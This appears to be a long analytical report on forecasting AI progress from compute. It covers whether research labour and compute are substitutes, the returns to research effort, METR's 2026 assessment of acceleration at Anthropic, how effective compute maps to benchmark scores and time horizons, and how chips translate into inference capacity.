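Labour can also be a bottleneck. Tadepalli treats research as a set of tasks that complement each other, some of which only humans can do. Running more copies of the same AI does little for those tasks. A more capable AI helps more, because it reduces the number of tasks that need a human. His model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

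### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). Their data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and researchers are substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

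They then redefined X, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger models. The second version counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. A FLOP became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if their researchers could not do without those experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

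The answer depends on whether researchers need a certain number of operations or a certain number of large experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the number of operations were what mattered, adding training compute to the calculation should not change the estimate. Adding it changed the estimate completely, which is evidence that researchers need large experiments.

The second version has worse data, though. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. The estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, although the two sources may define research and training differently.

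A wrong but constant ratio would not bias either result, because the method relies on changes over time, but a changing ratio could bias both. Assuming a constant ratio is a particular problem for the second version, because it implies that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, which leaves no variation in the input this version studies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

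The first estimate is also less stable than it looks. With only the data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. With a different calculation of compute prices, it falls to 0.89, which is just low enough to imply complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, which seems to overstate their agreement.

Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence in September 2026 and listed only this study of the question. They called its findings inconclusive, and Whitfill and Wu are both among their co-authors. A developer could get a better answer by randomly varying how much labour and compute its research teams receive, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper option, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

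### The returns parameter, r

Even with enough chips, research gets harder as the easy improvements run out. The returns parameter, r, measures how far extra effort makes up for this:

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of research inputs

Both growth rates are logarithmic. When A grows steadily, r equals λ/d in the production function. Doubling the research inputs eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency if r is 1, but doubling efficiency takes four times the inputs if r is 0.5.

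Whether r is above or below 1 matters once AI systems do the research, because doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Suppose labour is the only input, λ is 1, and the first doubling of A takes a year. If r is 2, the next two doublings take about eight and a half months and six months. If r is 0.5, they take two years and four years. If r is 1, every doubling takes a year.

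If research also needs experiments, an r above 1 may not be enough to keep progress accelerating. If the number of chips stays fixed, σ is 1, and labour has a weight of 0.55 in research effort, with experiment compute making up the rest, r has to exceed about 1.8. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiment compute eventually stops the acceleration at any positive value of d. The exception is if improvements get easier to find as A rises, but then even a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

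Cunningham and colleagues make a very rough estimate that r is about 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and that staff and experiment compute at the leading developers also roughly triple. If efficiency instead grows 10x a year, the same growth in inputs gives an r of 2.1. Past growth in efficiency came partly from larger training runs, so an r calculated this way overstates what research would achieve without them.

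One argument for steep diminishing returns is that companies have had to triple their staff and chips every year to keep efficiency growing at a roughly constant rate, and no company can triple its staff for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress takes ever more researchers.

### Can the feedback sustain itself?

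Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to research is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

r × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and estimate that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If r is 1, each additional point must then raise research productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

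At 9%, an initial 1% increase in research effort improves AI enough to add about 0.6% more, which in turn adds about 0.3%, and so on until the effect dies out. In this model, the total gain is about 2.4 times the initial one. The same multiplier would apply to a loss of research effort caused by a chip shortage.

The conclusion that the loop falls short depends heavily on how fast A grows. If A grows 6x a year, r rises to 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9.4%, very close to their 9% estimate. At 10x a year, the threshold is about 7.3%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. Both rates are plausible for frontier training. Faster growth in research inputs lowers r, however, and OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of compute for coding inference suggests that these inputs have recently grown much faster than 3x. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising, so they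 do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

An acceleration might also be temporary, because AI is likely to help more with some parts of training than with others. Suppose two necessary steps each take half of the compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to a tenth. The total falls to 55%, a gain of 1.8x. Even if that step needed no compute at all, the gain would only be 2x. Progress would then stall unless AI also improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making inference more efficient, and least with new network designs.

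Progress could also accelerate only on narrow tasks. A model that gets much better at optimising code may speed up AI research without becoming much more useful to the wider economy.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Cunningham and Whitfill both work there. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

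METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. The calculation includes several unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7x in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes the difference to the newer models in METR's data.

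Other reasonable ways of analysing METR's data gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x. Including models from all developers gave 1.4x, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models for benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x, so some acceleration is likely but its size is uncertain.

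METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If so, growth in algorithmic efficiency must have risen by more than 1.9x. Suppose that training compute grew 4x a year throughout, that efficiency originally grew 3x a year, and that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. For capability to grow 1.9x as fast, efficiency would have to grow about 28x a year, which is three times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. A figure this high may mean that part of the improvement is specific to the benchmarks, or that capability no longer follows effective compute in the same way.

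METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, but stressed that this was very uncertain and thought other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees reported that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because making an employee faster does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

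Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said it saw no sign of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion. thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the supporting analysis was also redacted. This is unfortunate, because an analysis of bottlenecks at a leading developer is the evidence most needed in the debate over σ.

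Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and found that it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

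### More AI or more experiments?

Growth in research compute can accelerate even if growth in training compute does not. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their additional ideas. After accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

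Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, the case where σ is 1. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles its speed. He says that his main result does not depend on this formula.

The argument is plausible, but it relies on Anthropic's incentives, and public data do not show how much the company's research compute grew. How much of the acceleration to credit to AI also depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, someone could credit AI with the whole gain, even though the experiments would not have happened without the chips. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for predicting the effect of a chip shortage, because it separates the part of the acceleration that a shortage could take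 away. He concludes that his argument strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

AI labour also depends on chips. A company that loses access to some of its hardware has to cut back on experiments, AI assistants or training runs, and cutting either of the first two slows research.

### Forecasting from hardware alone

Someone who predicts progress from chip supply can make two opposite mistakes. One is to assume that A keeps growing at its old rate when the growth of chip supply slows. Suppose that research labour and chips both grow 2.5x a year and r is 1, so A also grows 2.5x and effective compute grows 6.25x. Growth in chips then drops to 1.5x, while labour keeps its old pace. Once growth has settled at its new rate, the outcome depends on σ:

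| Labour and experiment compute are | Growth of A | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes | 2.5x | 3.75x |
| In between (Greenblatt's weights) | 2.0x | 3.0x |
| Strong complements | 1.5x | 2.25x |

A forecaster who adjusts only C would predict 3.75x in every case. That is probably too high even if labour and compute are substitutes, because AI systems running on chips do a growing part of the research labour.

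A shortage limits the next training run immediately, but its effect on research takes longer. Researchers keep the methods they already know, so A stays where it was and only its later growth slows. Forecasters can mostly ignore the effect on research over the next six months, but not over five years.

Progress can speed up even when hardware grows at a steady rate. Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, yet METR estimates that its models began improving almost twice as fast. The size of training runs alone would not have revealed the change. A count of all the company's chips might not have either, because a developer can move chips to research from training or serving customers without buying more.

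The most useful addition to a chip count would be a breakdown of how developers split their compute among final training runs, experiments and AI research assistants, and how that split changes over time. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish data on all three. They found no public figures for how much developers spend on inference for their own research.

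## How well does effective compute predict capability?

Forecasts of effective compute are given in FLOP, which must be converted into a measure of capability to predict what AI systems will be able to do. Researchers have measured this conversion for three outcomes: single-benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete.

### The ECI and the time horizon

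The ECI puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, assume that a model's score depends on how far its capability exceeds the difficulty of the benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(M − B)))

M is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and w is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. When M equals B, the model scores 50%. A program searches for the values of M, B and w that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation does not use training compute or release date, so any relation between the ECI and compute is a finding rather than an assumption.

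Only the differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It recalculates the whole index when it adds data, so older scores can move by a few points, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, a recent leader, is 159 to 166. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step.

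To measure time horizons, METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled humans doing. It then fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of human time rises. The model's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The time-horizon method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose roughly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore does not necessarily mean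 that AI is improving at a constant rate.

Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently about every four months. METR extended its tests in November 2026 with the publication of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities still grow exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

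The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models and keeping the rest for checking, and report an R² of 0.85. Based on their line, each point on the current ECI scale corresponds to a horizon about 17% longer. Growth of 14 points a year then implies that the horizon doubles every four months or slightly less, which matches METR's recent trend.

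### What ten times the compute buys

The cleanest way to measure the effect of compute is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. These models have the same algorithmic efficiency, so ten times the physical compute is also ten times the effective compute.

Meta trained its three Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model has an ECI of 115.4, the 70-billion model has 125.5, and the 405-billion model has 129.0. ECI therefore rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in compute between the first two models, but by under 5 between the second and third. The average slope that Ho and colleagues measured across three Llama generations converts to about 9 points.

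*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) did the same for time horizons, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families. However, most of these horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Only the Llama models were tested directly on METR's tasks, and with less care than METR usually takes.

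The largest single-benchmark study is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It used 809 models and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of academic knowledge.

| Outcome | Effect of 10x compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | +9 points (7 to 11 across families) | Ho and colleagues, Llama families |
| ECI | +15 points | Implied by the 0.065 points per 1% that Cunningham and colleagues use |
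| Time horizon | 2.8x longer | Whitfill and colleagues, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | From 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90% | Mertens and colleagues, all models, adjusted for date and developer |

Benchmark scores have a ceiling, so a tenfold increase in compute adds fewer percentage points to a model that already does well. The flattening within the Llama family is more worrying for forecasters, because the ECI and the time horizon have no such ceiling. Part of this flattening occurs because Meta trained the largest model on no more data than the smallest. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the least compute that would have reached the same loss. This improved the fit, but some flattening remained.

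Each order of magnitude of effective compute may add less capability as training runs grow. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) presents an argument by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson that returns will shrink so far that even the companies that scale fastest could gain little or no advantage on prominent measures. The ECI frontier shows no slowdown, but faster growth in algorithmic efficiency could be hiding diminishing returns.

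### How much compute explains

Mertens and colleagues split the variation in MMLU-Pro scores into four parts. Training compute explains 32%, lasting differences between developers explain 14%, and progress shared by all developers explains about 7%. The remaining 47% is unexplained variation between individual models. Among models from the major developers, compute explains 45%.

The variation that the equation leaves unexplained is large when expressed as compute. Even after accounting for date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If the equation predicts 50% for a model, the actual result would typically be between about 35% and 65%.

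For the best models, the paper attributes 80% to 90% of performance to compute. It compares Llama 2 70B, the leader in its first period, with GPT-4.5, the leader in its last. The score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a right answer). Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3. GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute and developer would suggest, which accounts for the remaining −1.3. A 5,000-fold difference in compute will dominate almost any comparison between two models, so this result does not mean that compute predicts a new frontier model's performance to within 10% or 20%.

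It also depends on a doubtful outside estimate that GPT-4.5's training used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a figure OpenAI has not published. That is eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. If GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.2 and the model's shortfall halves. Compute would still be the largest factor, as it was when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these outside estimates. However, they left out reasoning models, which have produced most of the progress at the frontier since late 2024.

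### The circularity objection

Effective compute is meant to predict capability, but researchers usually infer one of its two factors, efficiency, from capability. They raise their estimate of efficiency when a new model scores higher than expected and reduce it when the model scores lower, so effective compute fits the score either way.

For example, if the frontier on the ECI rises 14 points a year and ten times the compute is worth 9 points, effective compute is growing about 33x a year. Physical training compute grows about 5x a year, so efficiency must be growing between 6x and 7x. The 33x is calculated from the 14-point rise, so it can't explain that rise. If ten times the compute is instead worth 15 points, as in the table, the same data imply that efficiency grows only 1.7x a year, and the fit is equally good.

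Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress has the same weakness. In the full sample, shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 in under two years. The same formula gives about 51x for large models and 1.7x for small ones when applied to the paper's separate results for major developers. The results differ because the large models gained about three times as much in log-odds at fixed compute between the first and last periods, and their log-odds rise less than half as steeply with compute.

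The objection applies when a researcher can choose a new efficiency value for every model. It does not affect slopes measured within one recipe or physical compute, which analysts count without looking at benchmarks. The claim becomes testable when researchers cannot adjust efficiency for each model. An efficiency value estimated from one set of tasks should then also work for others, and a relation fitted to today's models should hold for later ones.

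### Predicting other tasks

Efficiency carries over reasonably well between tests with checkable answers. Over the same period, shared progress was worth 7.5x on MMLU-Pro and 11x on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Predicting the second figure from the first would give an error of less than a fifth of an order of magnitude. Epoch AI also reports that benchmark scores are well correlated, even across domains. But individual models are much harder to predict, because the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles widens from 41x on MMLU-Pro to 186x on MATH Level 5.

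The ECI and the time horizon agree less well once both are converted into compute. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 8x a year. If each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon 2.8x, that growth requires almost 100x more effective compute each year. Efficiency would have to grow about 20x a year, three times the rate implied by the ECI. Whitfill and colleagues estimated efficiency growth of 3.5x a year from the slower horizon trend up to 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x.

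Real work is a harder test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. In October 2026 they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Yet the line Ho and colleagues fitted, extended to Claude Fable 5's score in June, gives a 50% horizon of about 21 hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for inference systems.

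The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that METR's trend and extrapolations from the ECI badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He is right about the current level of capability, but his claim that the gap is widening depends on the success rate he chose. He uses the task length that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, which grew slowly from June to October. Growth was faster at lower success rates. The agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at these lower rates more than doubled in seven months. Compute may therefore predict the pace of improvement in real work better than the level of capability.

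### Predicting later models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a relation between compute and benchmark scores holds for later models. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers used models from one period to fit a curve for the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training compute. They then checked how many models from the next three months exceeded the curve. The curve uses only physical compute, so nobody could adjust an efficiency estimate afterwards to make it fit.

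On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. New models exceeded the curve too often on the mathematics benchmark and, to a lesser extent, on the instruction-following benchmark.

The curve did modestly better than a flat line that ignored compute, missing the intended share by 2.2 points on average instead of 3.6. But the researchers tested it only one quarter ahead and within the range of compute they had already seen. If efficiency grows 3x a year, it grows only 1.3x in three months, which would hardly move the curve. The study therefore gives little support to forecasts that look several years ahead, at much larger training runs.

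### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the acceleration of 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI has said that GPT-5 probably used less training compute, yet its ECI is 150.0, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Physical training compute therefore probably ranks the two models in the wrong order by capability.

Effective compute can account for the result only in hindsight. At 9 points per order of magnitude, a gain of 12.4 points corresponds to about a 22x increase in compute, so efficiency must have risen at least 22x in just over five months. A forecaster in February who assumed equal training compute and efficiency growth of 3x a year would have predicted a gain of about 2 points, or about 4 points with growth of 10x a year.

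Much of this gap arises because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already reached an ECI of 142.7 in December 2024. From o1 to GPT-5, the ECI rose at about 11 points a year, a little below the trend, so GPT-5 would not have surprised anyone extrapolating from reasoning models. Reasoning models also use more inference compute for each answer, and a calculation based on training compute alone counts the benefit of that extra compute as efficiency.

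The long-run trend shows the same change. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year after, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Physical training compute kept growing at about 5x a year. If each order of magnitude of effective compute adds 9 points, efficiency growth must have jumped from about 1.5x a year to more than 8x. Someone who extrapolated effective compute in early 2024 would have underestimated the ECI frontier two years later by about 14 points.

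Some separate evidence supports the jump. Epoch AI lists a gain of roughly 10x for early reasoning models on science and mathematics, which corresponds to about 9 points, or nearly two thirds of those 14. But nobody had that estimate before the models existed. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, because Epoch AI warns against relying on ECI estimates from before 2023.

### When one benchmark jumps

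Under the ECI's formula, the score on one benchmark can rise suddenly while the index stays exactly on trend. A year's growth of 14 points is about 0.6 units on the scale Ho and colleagues used. If a benchmark has a w of 10 (an illustrative value) and the frontier starts the year 0.3 units below its difficulty, the best score rises from 5% to 95% in twelve months. With a w of 2, the same progress raises the score from 36% to 64%.

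Forecasters cannot use effective compute to predict when such a jump will come unless they know the benchmark's difficulty. Most models score close to zero on a new benchmark, which makes it hard to tell how far they are from success. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks for this reason, which would mean that jumps often come earlier than expected.

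Some jumps reflect strength in a particular area. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than its overall capability predicts, while several Claude models score lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A single value of effective compute cannot represent these differences. A developer that focuses on programming can improve quickly there without unusual growth in compute or general efficiency.

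### Methods with no equivalent in old compute

A deeper objection is that effective compute is undefined when a new method does something the old ones could not have done with any amount of compute.

Effective-compute estimates for reasoning models depend on how the scaling trend is extrapolated. A developer could in principle have tried to match GPT-5 without step-by-step reasoning by scaling up GPT-4.5. If scores rose 9 points with each tenfold increase in compute, this would take 22 times as much compute. At the slope between the two largest Llama 3.1 models, it would take about 500 times as much. If the older methods level off below GPT-5's score, no amount of compute would be enough. Nobody is likely to run the experiment that would show which estimate is right.

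Defenders of the measure can reply that it works within a period in which methods improve gradually. When a new product has no counterpart in the old basket of goods, statisticians who measure inflation start a new basket and link it to the old one at a date when both exist. A forecaster could likewise start a new series with the first reasoning models and measure slopes and efficiency within it, without estimating how much compute 2023 methods would need to match GPT-5. The steady gain of 14 points a year since September 2024 suggests that such periods can last at least two years.

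The reply preserves effective compute as a valid unit but makes it less useful for forecasting. Long-range forecasts, such as Davidson's estimate of the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks, cover several orders of magnitude and probably more than one change of method. Forecasters also don't know in advance how long the current period will last. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 may be an early sign of another break.

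Forecasters can at least watch for a new kind of recipe. Zhang and colleagues note that it would put too many models above their curve, which would then need refitting. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling in the pace of progress became detectable within two to three months when it affected all models. However, their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulated histories that had none.

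## How does compute supply become deployed AI?

Effective compute usually describes only training, so forecasting deployment requires a separate calculation of inference capacity, which determines how much people can use a model. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, AI policy expert Lennart Heim notes that bigger models need more computation to run as well as to train, and that this went underreported for years.

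### From chips to tokens

The number of tokens (pieces of text) a group of chips can process is

tokens per second = chips × FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ FLOP per token

For short texts, the FLOP per token is about twice the number of parameters the model uses for that token, because each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition.

Kimi K2.6, for example, is an open model with a trillion parameters. It uses 32 billion of them for each token, so it needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks holds 72 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second. At 30% utilisation, the rack would process about 3.4 million of the model's tokens per second. If each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, only a ninth of the tokens processed, or about 375,000 per second, are output.

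Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates 400,000 for the same rack, model and type of request, using a much more detailed calculation. The close match depends on assuming 30% utilisation. The short formula leaves out attention, the operations a model uses to look back over earlier text, so its utilisation figure has to account for them. The formula becomes less accurate as the text gets longer.

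### When memory sets the limit

A model can process its whole input in parallel, but it writes output one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about the conversation so far. If reading takes longer than the arithmetic, memory bandwidth (the rate at which chips can read data from memory) limits how fast the model produces output.

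Reading a model's parameters from memory can take far longer than the arithmetic. In an example from *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, 20 H100s run a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds and reading the parameters takes 27 milliseconds, so utilisation is about 0.2%.

Providers get around this by serving many users at once, so that a single reading of the parameters can produce a token for each of them. The table applies Epoch AI's figures to the GB200 rack, on the assumption that the chips run at peak speed and can read data and calculate at the same time.

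| Users served at once | Time to read data for 1,000 tokens each | Time to calculate | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 0.15 s | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1.30 s | 1.31 s | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.87 s | 3.00 s | 667,000 |

With fewer than about 870 users, memory is the bottleneck and the chips' arithmetic units are partly idle. Beyond that, adding users only slows everyone down. Real hardware falls short of these figures. Epoch AI's model best fit 111 test runs when it assumed that chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth.

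Fast answers cost more because a provider has to serve fewer users at once to deliver them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates the highest speed available at each cost per token. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, the time per token grows with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large takes about twice as long.

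### Inference efficiency

Inference efficiency is the counterpart of algorithmic efficiency. It is the inference compute that a reference year's methods needed to do a task to a given standard, divided by the compute current methods need. Multiplying it by the physical compute used for inference gives the useful work done, measured as the compute the reference year's methods would have needed.

Inference efficiency rises when a smaller model can do the same task, or when a model needs fewer tokens to finish it. It can also rise while algorithmic efficiency falls, as when developers train a smaller model for longer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that this makes the model cheaper to run without making it worse.

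Some improvements fit the definition badly. Kimi K2.6 compresses the data it stores about the conversation, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention but greatly reduces the data that chips have to read. This counts as a loss of efficiency when measured in FLOP, even though it lets a provider serve more users. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. This raises output by 1.6x to 2x by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so the gain belongs in utilisation.

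Gundlach and colleagues derived the best available estimate of growth in inference efficiency, 3x a year, from the prices of open models. AI prices have fallen faster. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated the decline at 13x a year, and Epoch AI's estimates for individual performance levels range from 9x to 900x. These declines also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins, so using them as growth rates for efficiency would overstate how much work a given stock of chips can do.

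### How developers divide their compute

Only part of a developer's compute serves customers. The rest goes to research and development (R&D), which covers final training runs, experiments and the developer's own use of its models. The best recent data come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the filing to calculate the split between R&D and serving customers. The other figures in the table are Epoch AI estimates based mostly on press reports.

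| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion (projected) | Similar | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | At most 27% |

The two companies moved in opposite directions. Anthropic's serving share was at most 44% in the first half of 2025. Its 2026 figure leaves out free use of Claude, which cost up to $640 million. Including that cost would raise the share to about 34%. The OpenAI figures leave out models that Microsoft runs for its own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that decisions about such partners could change a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

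Epoch AI found that final training runs are a small part of R&D compute at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, as they are at OpenAI. It also notes that experiments use less of the chips' capacity than final runs do, so a dollar spent on experiments may buy fewer operations.

Serving capacity can therefore grow much faster or slower than a developer's stock of chips. For example, Anthropic could have doubled the compute it used for customers in early 2026 by cutting its R&D compute by roughly 40%, without buying more chips.

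Leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 40% of its world total of 15 million. Epoch AI points out that once their share nears its limit, their compute can grow only about as fast as total production.

### More training or longer answers

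In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied several techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, that exchange training compute for inference compute. Their rule of thumb was that a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more for inference.

Later data roughly agree. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on the science test GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,300 for the model trained with more. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

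The smaller model also uses less compute per token. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, each token takes about a third as much compute, so total inference compute rises only about 4.5x. Whether the trade saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. The small model saves nine tenths of the large model's training compute, but adds 3.5 times the large model's inference compute. It therefore saves compute overall only if the large model's total inference compute would have been less than about a quarter of its training compute.

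Popular models easily pass that point, so their developers have good reason to train more to save on inference. But Epoch AI says the trade-off usually works over a few orders of magnitude at most, with diminishing returns beyond that.

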